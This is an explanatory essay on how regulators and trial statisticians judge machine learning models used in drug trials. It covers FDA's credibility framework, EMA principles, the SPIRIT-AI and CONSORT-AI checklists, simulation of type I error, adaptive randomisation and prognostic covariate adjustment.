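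The US FDA's draft guidance *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) concentrates on documentation. Depending on the model's risk, sponsors should describe how they divided the data, what settings they used in training, how they tracked software versions, and where any pre-trained model came from. They should also explain any overlap between development and test data.

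### The reporting checklists

SPIRIT-AI, Cruz Rivera and colleagues' checklist, adds 15 items to the usual contents of a trial protocol. It is for trials in which the treatment or test under study is an AI system, such as software that spots polyps during a colonoscopy. *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence* presents CONSORT-AI, the companion checklist of 14 items for reports of finished trials.

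A protocol that follows SPIRIT-AI states the version of the algorithm, how staff obtain and select the input data, what happens when inputs are poor or missing, what the system outputs and how that output affects care. It also describes any fine-tuning at individual hospitals and any plan to analyse the system's errors. Under CONSORT-AI, the trial report should also state whether the version changed during the study. The item on poor or missing inputs first won 73% of the vote for SPIRIT-AI, below the 80% needed, and passed with 97% only after the experts reworded it.

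Both checklists are useful to a sponsor that uses a model inside a drug trial, but neither was written for that purpose and neither is enough. No SPIRIT-AI item covers a random seed or a recipe that learns from trial data. Cruz Rivera and colleagues left out systems that learn continuously because they knew of no tangible examples in healthcare. SPIRIT-AI was written to make reporting transparent, so a protocol can satisfy every item and still describe an invalid analysis.

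Researchers often omit the details that matter most for locking a model. *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions* covered 65 trials. The median trial met 90% of the applicable CONSORT-AI items, but reports consistently neglected the algorithm version. *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI* found that most reports gave only partial version information and that none described how the researchers handled poor or missing inputs.

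### When a fixed model changes anyway

If the model runs on a vendor's servers, the vendor may update it halfway through the trial without the sponsor noticing. If the model selects patients, the trial enrols somewhat different people after the update, but random assignment still makes the arms comparable. If the sponsor compares treated patients with the model's forecasts, the update can change the apparent effect of the drug. The sponsor can reduce the risk by holding its own copy of the weights or having the vendor keep one version running. It can also save every input and run a fixed set of test cases each week to detect a change. EMA expects the maker of a third-party model in a high-stakes role to have given regulators the details of its development beforehand.

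A language model may answer the same question differently each time because its software picks words partly at random, but a protocol can still fix the procedure for using it. If a model classifies a borderline patient as eligible 30% of the time, a recruiter who can ask three times will get at least one yes about 66% of the time. The protocol should therefore set the number of calls and how to combine the answers, and the software should store every answer. If each call is right 80% of the time and the errors are independent, a majority of five is right 94% of the time. Repetition does not correct an error that the model makes on every call. The FDA draft mentions repeatability studies as a way to measure the uncertainty that comes from varying answers.

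A new scanner changes a model's inputs even if the model's weights are fixed. Cruz Rivera and colleagues point out that image alterations invisible to people may completely change a model's output. EMA wants data-collection equipment to match specifications set in advance. If one hospital's new scanner makes every tumour look 3% larger, patients in both arms at that hospital share the error. If the control patients come from older records, only the treated patients have the error, and the drug looks worse than it is. Discarding unreadable scans can also bias the comparison. Under SPIRIT-AI, a patient whose scan fails the standard before random assignment may never enter the trial, but a patient whose later scan fails is already in an arm. If the drug makes patients too restless to lie still, dropping their blurred scans makes the arms no longer comparable.

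### Models that learn from unblinded data

A model that updates on results by treatment arm needs access to data that the sponsor, doctors and patients should not see. ICH wants anyone with that access to be independent of the sponsor and have no other role in the trial. For a learning system, this requirement should also cover the engineers who maintain the training software and read its error logs.

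The system's actions can also reveal the results. Suppose the protocol sets the skin trial's final size at 960 patients multiplied by (10 ÷ observed gain)². When the sponsor announces a target of 1,960, anyone who knows the formula can work out that the drug is ahead by 7 points. ICH suggests rules with only a few possible sample sizes, so that each one is consistent with a wide range of results. It also suggests putting the details in a confidential appendix to the committee's charter, and telling hospitals only that recruitment has not reached its target. A model's changes to the admission criteria are harder to disguise. If hospitals suddenly stop receiving approval to enroll mild cases, the doctors can guess where the drug seems to be failing.

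The weights can be just as revealing. If a model has learned from outcomes in both arms, anyone who has the weights can forecast each patient's outcome on the drug and on placebo, and the average difference across patients estimates the interim result. A sponsor should therefore guard the weights as closely as the unblinded data. EMA encourages publishing models before a pivotal trial, but this suits a locked model, not one that is still learning. For a learning model, the sponsor could publish a checksum of the update rule at the start and the rule itself when the trial ends, so that outsiders can confirm the rule did not change.

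## Simulation: estimating how a trial design behaves

A simulation runs a trial thousands of times on computer-generated patients to estimate the design's operating characteristics, such as its type I error rate, power and average sample size.

### One simulation, step by step

Suppose the skin-disease sponsor wants to restrict the trial to one disease severity halfway through. The trial first enrols 480 patients, half with mild disease and half with severe disease, and compares the drug with placebo in each group. The next 480 patients all have whichever severity produced the higher z-score. The final analysis pools all patients of that severity from both halves, and the trial succeeds if the z-score is above 1.96.

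To estimate the type I error, a programmer simulates patients for whom the drug does nothing. Each mild patient has a 45% chance of clear skin and each severe patient a 15% chance, whichever pill they take. The program assigns the pills at random, draws the outcomes, picks a disease type, simulates 480 more patients of that type and runs the final test. Any success is a false positive. In 100,000 runs with new random numbers each time, about 4,200 succeed, so the type I error is about 4.2%, well above the 2.5% limit. The error is too high because the final test also counts the lucky early results that led to the type being chosen.

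Next the programmer varies the assumptions. The figure barely changes with placebo rates of 60% and 30%, or with four severe patients for every mild one. The fault is therefore in the analysis, which the sponsor has to change, for instance by using a combination test with closed testing. The programmer should also try a drug that works in mild disease but not in severe disease, because a claim that it works in severe disease would then be false even though the drug helps some patients. To estimate power, the programmer gives the drug a real effect and counts successes again.

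A statistician could calculate the 4.2% with a formula because there are only two disease types. If a machine learning model picked the subgroup from thirty traits and a photograph, the statistician would have no formula, but the same program would work with the model in place of the simple comparison.

### How many runs, and what they cost

A simulated error rate is an estimate, and its standard error is √(p(1 − p)/N), where p is the true rate and N is the number of runs. For a true rate of 2.5%, 100,000 runs give a 95% margin of error of about ±0.1 percentage points. With 1,000 runs the margin is about ±1 point, so a design with a true rate of 2.5% could come out at 3.4%. In the E20 draft, ICH suggests 100,000 or more runs per scenario for the type I error and accepts fewer for power. With 10,000 runs, an estimate of 90% power is accurate to about ±0.6 points, which is enough to choose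 a sample size.

Too few runs also make it easier to pass a bad design. If the true rate is 3.2%, about 12% of simulation studies with 1,000 runs will give an estimate of 2.5% or less, so a sponsor that tried several random seeds could soon find one that passed. With 100,000 runs this would practically never happen. Chance can also make a sound design appear to fail. If the true rate is 2.5% in all 50 simulated scenarios, the highest estimate will be about 2.6% even with 100,000 runs per scenario. The sensible response is to rerun that scenario with a new seed and more runs.

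The number of runs matters little when each takes a fraction of a second. If the design retrains a model in every run and training takes ten minutes, 100,000 runs take about 16,700 computing hours, or about 17 hours on a thousand machines. Twenty scenarios would take about 333,000 computing hours. The sponsor could simulate the trial with a smaller model that trains in seconds, but would need to show that the two models make similar choices for the results to apply to the planned trial.

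A locked model doesn't need to be retrained during the simulation. If it can score all the patients in a simulated trial in one second, 100,000 runs take about 28 hours. The skin sponsor could reduce the computation further by scoring its 5,000 held-out records once, then drawing simulated patients from those records instead of the training records.

A locked model may also need fewer simulations. If it only decides who enters the trial, random assignment and a valid final test protect the type I error, so the sponsor needs simulation mainly to estimate power. A model that retrains can get much of the same benefit if the design uses a combination test with preset weights, which is proven to control the type I error despite the adaptation. A thousand simulated trials with retraining would take 167 hours and estimate a power of 90% to within about 2 percentage points.

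### Choosing the scenarios

ICH wants the scenarios to cover the plausible range of treatment effects and nuisance parameters, such as the placebo response rate, as well as how fast patients enrol and how many drop out. The sponsor has to justify that range from earlier trials, publications and expert opinion. The sponsor also has to simulate a benchmark design whose behaviour is already well understood, such as an ordinary trial with no interim changes. The benchmark shows what the adaptation gains and helps check the program. If the simulated ordinary trial doesn't have a type I error close to 2.5%, there is probably a bug.

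The sponsor submits a report on the simulations before the trial starts. If the sponsor wrote its own software, it also supplies the commented code, instructions and the starting seed. ICH also asks for worked examples of single simulated trials, including some that fail. These help the monitoring committee, which will see only one trial and has to recognise the situations that call for a change.

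A simulation report can't cover every scenario in which the drug has no effect, as the E20 draft acknowledges. Testing five values for each of six assumptions takes 15,625 scenarios, and the type I error rate could still peak between two of them. ICH accepts a grid of values if the sponsor can show that it is fine enough, for example because the error rate only rises or only falls as a parameter increases.

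Berry Consultants (2025), a firm that designs adaptive trials for sponsors, objects to the draft's statement that simulation always adds uncertainty. It argues that designers often know which way a nuisance parameter pushes the type I error, and so can simulate the worst plausible case. This argument is good for designs whose mechanics statisticians understand, but weaker for a learning algorithm, because a small change in the inputs may alter whom the algorithm favours, and nobody may be able to identify the worst case in advance.

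The firm also wants sponsors to leave out simulations of equally complex designs that they rejected, because preparing and reviewing them takes too long. That seems reasonable if the report still covers the benchmark and every scenario the sponsor ran for the chosen design.

### Simulated patients that suit the model

According to ICH, it is often enough to draw simulated patients from a normal distribution with a mean and variance from earlier trials. A sponsor may also fit a more complex model to earlier results to generate, for example, each patient's course over several months. The simulation becomes circular if the sponsor generates patients with the same kind of model as the one under test, or with a model trained on the same records. The simulated patients then follow the patterns that the tested model has learned, so the simulation cannot reveal patterns that neither model captures.

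Suppose the sponsor of the skin trial drops the placebo arm and compares 480 treated patients with a forecast that 30% would have cleared up on placebo. The sponsor simulates patients from the old records, where the placebo rate was 30%, and finds a type I error rate of 2.5%. But care has improved since then, and 35% of today's patients would clear up without the drug. A drug with no effect would therefore pass about two times in three. Running more simulations would not reveal the problem, because they would all use the 30% rate.

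The remedy is to simulate patients for whom the model is wrong, and to report how wrong it has to be before the error rate becomes unacceptable. In this example a very small error is enough, because the type I error already reaches 5% if the true placebo rate is 30.6%. The sponsor can also generate patients with a different type of model, draw them from records that the developers never used, or blur the photographs to mimic a worse camera. Existing records, even those the developers never used, can't show how future patients will differ.

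Circular simulations do less damage when the trial has a randomised placebo arm and uses the model only on data from before randomisation. They may still exaggerate the model's accuracy, and therefore the trial's power, so the sponsor may recruit too few patients, but they would not make an ineffective drug more likely to pass.

Circularity also affects a Berry Consultants proposal for survival trials, where early data on patients who are still alive can leak information about the second stage. They suggest that sponsors simulate the leak, and say that in many cases it is too small to threaten the trial. But the size of the simulated leak depends on how strongly the programmer assumes early scans predict later deaths. If a machine learning model reads the scans, nobody knows how strong that relationship is, and a simulation that understates it will also understate the leak.

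### Assigning patients by results so far

Response-adaptive randomisation is a good test of these methods because an algorithm changes the randomisation that normally protects the trial. Each patient still receives a random assignment, but the odds depend on earlier patients' outcomes. Many of the algorithms come from the bandit problem, named after slot machines, in which a gambler has to divide plays between learning which of several machines pays best and using the one that seems best so far.

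One old solution, from William Thompson in 1933, sets a patient's chance of getting each treatment equal to the probability, given the results so far, that it is the better one. Trials often use a milder version that starts near equal odds. *A Computational Method for Type I Error Rate Control* (Baas, Pin and colleagues, 2025) tested a version in which, if the drug has a 90% probability of being better, the next patient has a 63% chance of getting it halfway through the trial and a 75% chance at the end.

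The advantage of this approach is that fewer patients get the worse treatment. ICH points out that, even when the statistics are sound, a trial that gives most patients the most effective treatment may provide too little information about one that is slightly less effective but safer. The approach also needs quick results. If the skin trial enrolled 20 patients a week, 240 people would have joined before the first twelve-week outcome arrived.

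#### How a time trend produces false positives

Suppose the drug in the skin trial has no effect. The trial splits its first 480 patients equally between the arms, then assigns three quarters of the remaining 480 to whichever arm is ahead. If the share of patients whose skin clears stays at 30% throughout the trial, an ordinary test has a type I error rate of about 2.5%.

Now suppose that later patients are healthier, and 40% of them clear up on either pill. If the drug was ahead by luck at the halfway point, it gets 360 of these healthier patients and placebo gets 120. From this imbalance alone, we would expect 36% of the drug arm to clear up across the whole trial, against 33% of the placebo arm, and the drug's early luck adds to the gap. The overall type I error rises to about 12%. A simulation shows this increase only if the programmer includes a trend in patients' health over time.

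Berry Consultants object that the E20 draft's warning about trends describes a naive use of the method that careful designers already avoid. The problem does have known solutions, including the preset stage weights that ICH recommends. But each one reduces power, so a sponsor who uses one to guard against trends can't also claim the naive design's power.

#### Re-randomisation and its price

The re-randomisation test that produced the skin trial's original p-value can also account for trends without modelling them. The computer keeps each patient's outcome and place in the enrolment order, and reruns the assignment algorithm from the start with new random numbers. The algorithm updates its odds along the way, as it did in the trial. The healthier patients arrive late in every rerun too, so the test allows for the advantage they give the favoured arm.

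This works for any algorithm, even an opaque one, as long as the sponsor can rerun it exactly. If each rerun needs ten minutes of training, computing one p-value from 10,000 reruns takes about 1,700 hours. Estimating the trial's power from 1,000 simulated trials would take a thousand times as long.

The test can also lose power, as ICH warns. If an algorithm is nearly certain to make the same assignments each time, the reruns look like the real trial and even a strong result doesn't stand out. Many bandit algorithms always pick the arm with the best score, so only one set of assignments is possible and the p-value is always 1. ICH discourages such deterministic rules anyway, because they carry a high risk of bias and may make the next assignment predictable.

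#### Exact computation

Some algorithms aim for power instead of better care for the patients in the trial. An arm with more variable outcomes needs more patients for an equally precise estimate, so Neyman allocation assigns patients in proportion to each arm's standard deviation. For a yes-or-no outcome, the control group's share is

√(p₀(1 − p₀)) ÷ [√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + √(p₁(1 − p₁))],

where p₀ and p₁ are the success rates on control and on the new treatment. If these are 50% and 90%, the control group gets 62.5% of the patients, so most people receive the worse treatment. Nobody knows the rates in advance, and the algorithm has to estimate them as the trial goes on.

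Baas and colleagues found that this estimation can badly inflate the type I error. With a two-sided limit of 5%, the usual test's type I error reached about 15%, both with 50 patients and with 250. The worst cases occurred when the success rate on both treatments was near 0% or 100%, where small differences in the estimated rates can change the target share a lot. Estimated rates of 50% and 52% give an even split, while 97% and 99% give the control group 63%. A sponsor that simulated only mid-range success rates could have missed the problem. Baas and colleagues also cite an earlier study of another algorithm with the same target, in which the error rate was 82.2% with 50 patients.

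Their solution replaces simulation with an exact calculation. A trial of 50 patients with yes-or-no outcomes can unfold in about 10³⁰ ways, but the test needs only the final number of patients and successes on each arm, which can take at most 23,426 combinations of values. For each combination, a computer can add up the probabilities of all the assignment sequences that lead to it, without using the success rates. The statistician can then insert any success rate, find the one that produces the most false positives, and tighten the threshold until the false positive rate at that success rate is at most 5%. Within the model's assumptions, this removes the random error of simulation and most of the concern about untested scenarios. The algorithm handles up to 1,000 patients, compared with a previous practical limit of about 100.

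The stricter threshold reduces power, so Baas and colleagues also built constrained designs, in which an optimiser searches for the assignment rule with the highest average power while limiting the type I error on average and at 21 success rates from 0% to 100%. One version also requires that, on average, at least half of the patients get the better treatment. The table gives the highest power each design reached with any of the exact tests.

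| Patients | Success rates, control and new treatment | Equal allocation | Neyman allocation | Thompson-type allocation | Constrained design that protects patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1% and 20% | 64.2% | 51.3% | 55.0% | 70.5% |
| 50 | 30% and 60% | 53.5% | 55.7% | 51.6% | 57.0% |
| 250 | 1% and 5% | 45.5% | 36.0% | 39.7% | 42.5% |
| 250 | 30% and 50% | 89.7% | 90.1% | 86.0% | 90.3% |

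Neyman allocation, which is meant to maximise power, often had less power than an even split once the error rate was controlled. The constrained design did better in small trials. With 250 patients, it gained at most 1.2 points of power over an even split at the tabulated success rates and lost 3 points at success rates of 1% and 5%, though it sometimes sent about 95% of patients to the better treatment.

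These exact tests don't solve the problem of time trends, because they assume that each treatment's success rate stays the same throughout the trial. They also assume that every outcome is known before the next patient arrives. When Baas and colleagues used a re-randomisation test instead, the constrained designs often had the lowest power. One likely reason is that these designs assign patients with probabilities of only 5%, 50% or 95%, so the re-randomised assignments vary too little. For trials where the success rates may change, they suggest a tempered form of Neyman allocation, which reverts to an even split whenever the formula would favour the treatment that seems worse. A sponsor therefore has to decide which threat is more serious before it picks an algorithm, since the design that performs best under one test can perform poorly under the other.

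### FDA's programme for complex designs

Sponsors can discuss designs like these with regulators before the trial. FDA's Complex Innovative Trial Design programme began as a pilot in August 2018 and continues through the 2027 fiscal year. It gives selected sponsors extra meetings with agency staff, and in return FDA may present their designs publicly as case studies, even before it approves the drug. Selection does not mean that FDA has accepted the simulations.

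Before FDA grants the meeting, the agency and the sponsor agree case by case on what FDA may disclose, according to FDA's *Complex Innovative Trial Design Pilot Meeting Program Frequently Asked Questions*. FDA's slides on the process, *Complex Innovative Trial Designs (CID) Paired Meeting Program*, list simulations among the elements the agency generally expects to disclose, along with the analysis plan and the reasons for choosing the design.

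The published record is small. Early in the pilot, Citeline's *US FDA And Sponsors Resolve Disclosure Issues* reported that FDA had accepted four proposals, in neurology, pain relief and rheumatology, which officials could discuss only in limited detail. FDA published a set of case studies on 18 January 2022 (BioWorld, *US FDA advances innovative trial pilot*, 2022). Each of the three describes the innovative parts of one accepted design (RAPS, *FDA offers examples of innovative study designs*).

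Three case studies can show a sponsor what a discussion with FDA covers, but they can't establish how many scenarios are enough or how much model error is acceptable in each. FDA had also promised to publish internal procedures for evaluating designs that depend on simulation, but had not yet done so when AgencyIQ's *FDA announces continuation of program to support ‘complex’ and ‘innovative’ trial designs* covered the programme's renewal.

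## Model credibility: how regulators judge a model for a given use

Simulations and proofs show how a trial design behaves, but a sponsor also has to persuade regulators that the model used in the design is good enough for its intended use. In the United States, the main text on this is FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI, which centers on credibility. FDA defines credibility as trust, established through evidence, in a model's performance for a particular context of use. The context of use is the model's specific role and scope in answering one stated question, so a model can be credible only for a specific use.

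FDA adapted the draft's main concepts from an engineering standard for physics-based models of medical devices. In the notice announcing the draft, FDA said it also drew on its reviews of over 300 submissions with AI components and on more than 800 public comments on two earlier discussion papers. The draft covers models whose output supports a decision about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. It excludes drug discovery. It also excludes office tools, such as software that helps write a submission, if they don't affect patient safety or the reliability of study results.

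### The seven steps in FDA's example

FDA's example is a hypothetical Drug A, which can cause a life-threatening reaction. In earlier trials, every participant stayed in hospital for 24 hours after dosing. Those trials showed that some participants were at low risk, so the sponsor now wants to use a model to identify such participants and let them go home.

In step 1, the sponsor defines the question of interest. Here, the question is which participants are low risk and do not need inpatient monitoring. In step 2, the sponsor defines the context of use. The model will classify participants as low or high risk from their baseline characteristics and lab values, and this classification alone will determine who goes home.

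Step 3 is to assess the model risk, which combines two ratings. Model influence is how much the model's evidence counts relative to the other evidence on the question. Decision consequence is how serious the harm from a wrong decision would be, and FDA recommends considering both the severity and the probability of that harm. In the Drug A example, the model risk is high because both ratings are high. Influence is high because the model's output alone determines who goes home, and consequence is high because a participant sent home by mistake could have the reaction where nobody can treat it properly.

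The sponsor has to rate the model's influence and the consequence of a wrong decision separately, and rate the consequence without considering how the model will be used. In FDA's other example, a model checks photographs of every vial of an injectable drug for the right fill volume. A wrong volume could lead to medication errors, so the consequence is high. Staff also measure a sample of vials from each batch, so the model's influence is low and its risk is medium. A sponsor can thus reduce the risk by adding other evidence, but only if that evidence is independent of the model. Approval by a doctor who accepts whatever the model recommends adds very little independent evidence.

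Step 4 is a credibility assessment plan, which should be more demanding for riskier models. The plan describes the model, its data and its training, and how the sponsor will evaluate the finished model on test data. FDA wants the test data to be independent of the data used to develop the model, for instance from a different trial or health system. Many machine learning developers use the word "validation" for the data they use to choose between versions of a model. FDA avoids that usage. A sponsor's reported "validation accuracy" may therefore have been measured on data that helped to shape the model.

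Suppose Drug A's sponsor tests its model on 1,000 past participants, of whom 50 had the reaction. The model rates 45 of the 50 as high risk, so its sensitivity, the share of real cases it identifies, is 90%. It also rates 190 of the other 950 as high risk. The remaining 765 people would go home, and 760 of them would be fine, so the negative predictive value is 99.3%. The other five would have a life-threatening reaction at home. The negative predictive value is high mainly because the reaction is rare, and 95% of participants would be fine even if the sponsor sent everyone home.

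FDA wants a confidence interval with every such estimate. With only 50 cases, the 95% interval for the sensitivity runs from about 79% to 96%, so the sponsor cannot rule out that the model misses one case in five. The sponsor should also explain how well the test data match the people in the new trial. If the new participants are sicker and 15% have the reaction, a model with the same sensitivity would send home 15 people per 1,000 who then have the reaction, instead of five.

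When a person works with the model, FDA wants the sponsor to evaluate the two together. A nurse who can overrule the Drug A model might catch some of its mistakes, or might send home people the model had correctly classified as needing to stay.

In step 5 the sponsor carries out the plan, ideally after discussing it with FDA. In step 6 the sponsor reports the results and any deviations from the plan. The sponsor either submits this report or keeps it ready for an inspection, depending on what it agrees with FDA.

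Step 7 is to decide whether the model is adequate for its context of use. If it falls short, FDA lists five options, and Drug A's sponsor could use any of them:

- Add other evidence, such as a blood test six hours after dosing, so that the model has less influence.
- Test the model more rigorously or train it on more data.
- Add controls that limit the harm, such as a nurse who visits everyone at home that evening.
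- Try a different kind of model.
- Reject or narrow the use, for example by keeping everyone in hospital as before.

### Measures of a model and measures of a trial

FDA's list of performance measures for step 4 includes sensitivity, specificity, predictive values and the area under the ROC curve (AUC). The AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who has the outcome than to one who doesn't. Random scoring gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. All of these measures evaluate the model by comparing its output with the facts about individual patients, whereas type I error is a property of the trial.

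The draft does not use the phrase "type I error." It uses "false positive" to mean a patient whom the model wrongly flags, not an ineffective drug that passes its trial. A model can do well on measures of one kind of error and badly on measures of the other, as in the example below of a hypothetical lung cancer drug that has no effect.

Among patients with this cancer, 20% die within three months and 50% are alive after a year. The sponsor wants to enrol only patients who will live at least three months, since the drug would need that long to work. It trains a model to identify them.

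Suppose first that the model is nearly useless, with an AUC of 0.52. It would fail any sensible performance test, and it excludes patients more or less at random. But the sponsor then randomly assigns the enrolled patients to the drug or placebo, so the type I error rate is still 2.5%. If the drug works, the model reduces the trial's power somewhat.

Now suppose the model is excellent, with an AUC of 0.96. It catches 90% of the patients who will die within three months and wrongly turns away only 10% of the others. This time the sponsor gives the drug to all 200 enrolled patients and compares them with the 50% one-year survival in hospital records. Out of every 1,000 people screened, the model admits 740. If the people it wrongly turns away have the same prospects as the others who survive three months, about 450 of those admitted will be alive after a year even if the drug does nothing.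 That is 61%, or 11 points above the hospital records, so the sponsor would declare a worthless drug successful about 87% of the time.

The model's accuracy caused the false finding. If its predictions had been random, the treated patients would have had the same 50% survival as the patients in the records, and the type I error rate would have been about 2.5%. The sponsor could have avoided the problem by randomising, or by applying the same model to the records, but the model's test results would not have shown that either step was needed.

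FDA rightly rates the risk of the Drug A model as high, because a mistake could kill someone. But in a randomised trial where the model used only data from before dosing, its mistakes would not by themselves make an ineffective drug look effective.

In FDA's defence, the draft also covers manufacturing, animal studies and the monitoring of drugs already on sale, where type I error is often irrelevant, and FDA states that its list of activities is not exhaustive. The framework can also catch the cancer trial's flaw, depending on how the sponsor words the question in step 1. If the question is "Does this drug improve survival?", a wrong answer means approving a useless drug, and both the sponsor and FDA would have to consider how the model affects the comparison. If the question is "Which patients will live for three months?", the model predicts this very well and the flaw goes unnoticed.

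### EMA's categories and the joint principles

In its 2024 reflection paper, EMA describes a use of AI as "high patient risk" if it affects patients' safety and "high regulatory impact" if it has a substantial effect on a regulator's decision. The Drug A model would be high patient risk, and the cancer model would be high regulatory impact.

FDA combines the risk to participants and the risk to the trial's conclusion in a single rating, decision consequence. EMA separates them, which is more useful to a trial statistician. EMA also protects the error rate directly in pivotal trials by requiring sponsors to freeze their models before unblinding. FDA's scheme has the advantage of rating the model's influence separately, so a sponsor can easily see that relying less on the model would make a risky use safer.

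The two agencies list ten common principles in EMA's *Guiding principles of good AI practice in drug development* (2026). Three closely match FDA's draft: a clear context of use, validation and oversight proportionate to the model's risk, and performance tests that cover the complete system, including the people who use it. The other seven concern human-centred values, compliance with existing standards, expertise from several disciplines, documentation of data, sound model design, monitoring over the model's lifetime, and plain-language information for users and patients. RAPS observed that the principles resemble the machine learning principles that regulators had already adopted for medical devices.

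A sponsor can reasonably use these principles to describe a model's context of use and risk in the same terms to both agencies, but they don't specify how much evidence is enough. Each principle is at most a few sentences long, and none mentions type I error or gives a number. The agencies present them as a foundation for good practice that they and others have yet to develop.

### Is the framework too general?

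A trial statistician could fairly complain that FDA's draft doesn't specify what to test. Its two examples stop at step 3, just before the sponsor has to choose its tests. Step 4 is a general list, with no minimum score for any measure and no scenarios to simulate. ICH's E20 draft, by contrast, suggests how many simulated trials to run per scenario. The statistician on the cancer trial could complete every item on FDA's list and still not notice that the treated patients differ from those in the records.

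FDA replies that the right tests depend on details of each drug programme that no hypothetical example could capture, so sponsors should work out the tests with the agency. It strongly encourages sponsors to meet with it early and bring at least the question, the context of use, the model risk and the tests they propose. The detailed plan can follow once FDA has responded. Sponsors can use an ordinary formal meeting or the Complex Innovative Trial Design programme. Developers who want FDA to qualify a tool for use in many drug programmes have a separate route.

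No single test would suit both a model that inspects vials and one that stands in for a placebo arm, and a fixed list of tests would soon be out of date. But a few uses recur in trials, and FDA could publish a worked plan for each. It should have enough material, since its drug centre has received over 800 submissions with AI components since 2016, according to Tala Fakhouri, a former FDA official whom the agency named as a contact for the draft. RAPS reported that Fakhouri listed patient selection, outcome prediction and digital twins (simulated counterparts of real patients) among the uses.

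Private meetings also help only the sponsors that attend them. A small company that relies on the draft may not know to ask about type I error, which a large company's statisticians will raise without prompting. FDA seems to have had some doubts about access, since it asked for comments on whether its meeting options were sufficient.

For now, a sponsor can fill the gap by including the trial's conclusion in the step 1 question and adding its own test to step 4 of how wrong the model can be before the type I error rate exceeds 2.5%. FDA can then accept the proposal or ask for something else, which is a more useful discussion than one about the AUC.

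### Where US policy stands

FDA does not appear to have finalised the draft as of early December 2026, 20 months after the deadline for comments. FDA marks it "Not for implementation" on its website, and Drug Discovery News listed it as still pending in 2026. In July, *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more* (Eglovitch, 2026) reported that the drug centre also planned guidance on software assurance for AI-based systems in manufacturing and clinical investigations. That guidance would help show that a system's software works as intended, but the excellent cancer model also worked as intended. The centre is not bound to issue the guidance on its list.

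The FDA has lost many of its leaders this year. Makary resigned as commissioner in May, and the lead drug and vaccine regulators were among the allies who left with him (Bloomberg Government, *FDA Swaps Top Drug and Vaccine Regulators in Staff Overhaul*, 2026). The chief AI officer and the acting chief information officer have also left (Bilodeau, *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, 2026). In November the White House withdrew Heidi Overton's nomination for commissioner (Scripps News, *White House pulls FDA nominee Heidi Overton*, 2026). The acting commissioner, Kyle Diamantas, then resigned effective 4 December, and Sara Brenner was named to replace him (Bascom and Cooper, *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner*, 2026).

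None of this had changed FDA's policy on sponsors' use of AI by late July, and Fakhouri told PharmaVoice that she did not expect it to. Delay is more likely. She estimated that even the fastest new guidance would probably take a year, which she called very slow "in the age of AI".

FDA has also proposed a pilot programme for AI in early-phase trials, where AI might help to choose doses, monitor safety or decide whether a drug should advance to the next phase. In its April 2026 request for comments, *AI-Enabled Optimization of Early-Phase Clinical Trials Pilot Program*, the agency said it would apply the considerations in the 2025 draft. It also asked which measures it should use for a model's accuracy and stability, and how to compare AI-supported decisions with traditional ones. According to RAPS's *FDA asked to clarify AI pilot objectives for early-phase clinical trials*, companies and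 academics responded by asking for clearer objectives and specific metrics.

FDA had planned to launch the pilot in the summer, but FDA (2026) extended the comment period to 29 June, and the pilot does not appear to have launched. Even if it goes ahead, it may not help much with the question of type I error, because early-phase trials mostly explore doses and safety, and a sponsor normally still has to run a confirmatory trial afterwards.

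Anyone looking for the final guidance may need to search for "super intelligence", or SI. FDA has used this term in place of "artificial intelligence" since 16 November 2026 because of an executive order, and the change applies to all its official correspondence, websites, reports and policy documents (RAPS's *FDA to refer to AI as ‘super intelligence’ going forward*). FDA's website describes SI as technology "formerly known as artificial intelligence or AI" (FDA, 2026), so the new name does not imply a more capable system. The sponsor of a model that forecasts who will recover on placebo, for example, has to show the same things about it as before.

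## Predicted outcomes as a covariate in the analysis

A sponsor that forecasts how patients would fare on placebo puts the trial's conclusion at least risk by using the forecast as a covariate. A covariate is a fact about each patient, such as age or disease severity, that statisticians account for when they compare the trial's arms. They have adjusted for covariates since the 1930s. A machine learning model can combine dozens of these facts into one number, called a prognostic score, and the sponsor can adjust for that score.

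Unlearn, a San Francisco company, calls its version prognostic covariate adjustment, or PROCOVA. The sponsor trains a model on control patients from past trials and other records, then locks it. The model forecasts each new participant's outcome on placebo from data taken before randomisation. After the trial, a statistician fits the linear regression

Y = β₀ + τT + βS + error,

where Y is the patient's outcome, T is 1 for the drug and 0 for placebo, and S is the score. The estimate of τ is the estimated effect of the drug.

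### Why a bad forecast does not mislead the trial

Suppose the skin trial measures improvement on a 100-point scale. The drug arm improves by 20 points on average and the placebo arm by 12, a difference of 8. Using only entry data, the model predicted that on placebo the drug arm would improve by 12 points and the placebo arm by 10. By chance, the drug arm got patients with better prospects. If each extra point of predicted improvement goes with 0.8 points of actual improvement, the regression attributes 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 points of the difference to this imbalance and estimates the drug's effect as 8 − 1.6 = 6.4 points.

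In a large trial, the adjusted estimate is approximately

(mean outcome on drug − mean outcome on placebo) − b × (mean score on drug − mean score on placebo),

where b is the slope, 0.8 here. The second bracket averages zero over repeated trials, because a computer assigned the patients at random and the score uses only earlier data. That holds for any model, so subtracting a multiple of the bracket leaves the estimate right on average. If the model forecasts ten points too many for everybody, the error cancels between the arms, as it would not if the forecast replaced the placebo arm. If its forecasts are pure noise, the slope comes out near zero and the correction nearly vanishes.

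The argument holds only if the sponsor defines the score independently of the trial's data. It would also fail for a score that used a measurement from, say, week 4, because the drug might already have changed that measurement, and adjusting for it would subtract part of the drug's effect.

### What a correlation is worth

The gain depends on ρ, the correlation between score and outcome. Let σ be the standard deviation of the outcome and s that of the score. After adjustment with slope b, the variance left in each patient's result is

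σ² − 2bρσs + b²s².

This variance is smallest when b = ρσ/s, the slope that the regression estimates, where it equals σ²(1 − ρ²). The number of patients needed for a given power is proportional to the variance, so it is also multiplied by 1 − ρ². A correlation of 0.3 reduces the number of patients needed by 9%, 0.5 by 25% and 0.8 by 64%.

Suppose the standard deviation is 25 points and the sponsor wants 80% power to detect a gain of 7. Without adjustment, the trial needs 400 patients. The sponsor expects the predicted score to have a correlation of 0.5 with the outcome, so it enrols 300. If the correlation in the new trial is only 0.3, the trial needed 364 patients, and its power is about 72%. If the score is uncorrelated with the outcome, the power is about 68%. The type I error rate is 2.5% in every case. A bad model mainly harms the sponsor, but the 300 participants have also joined a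 trial that is more likely than they were told to miss a drug that works.

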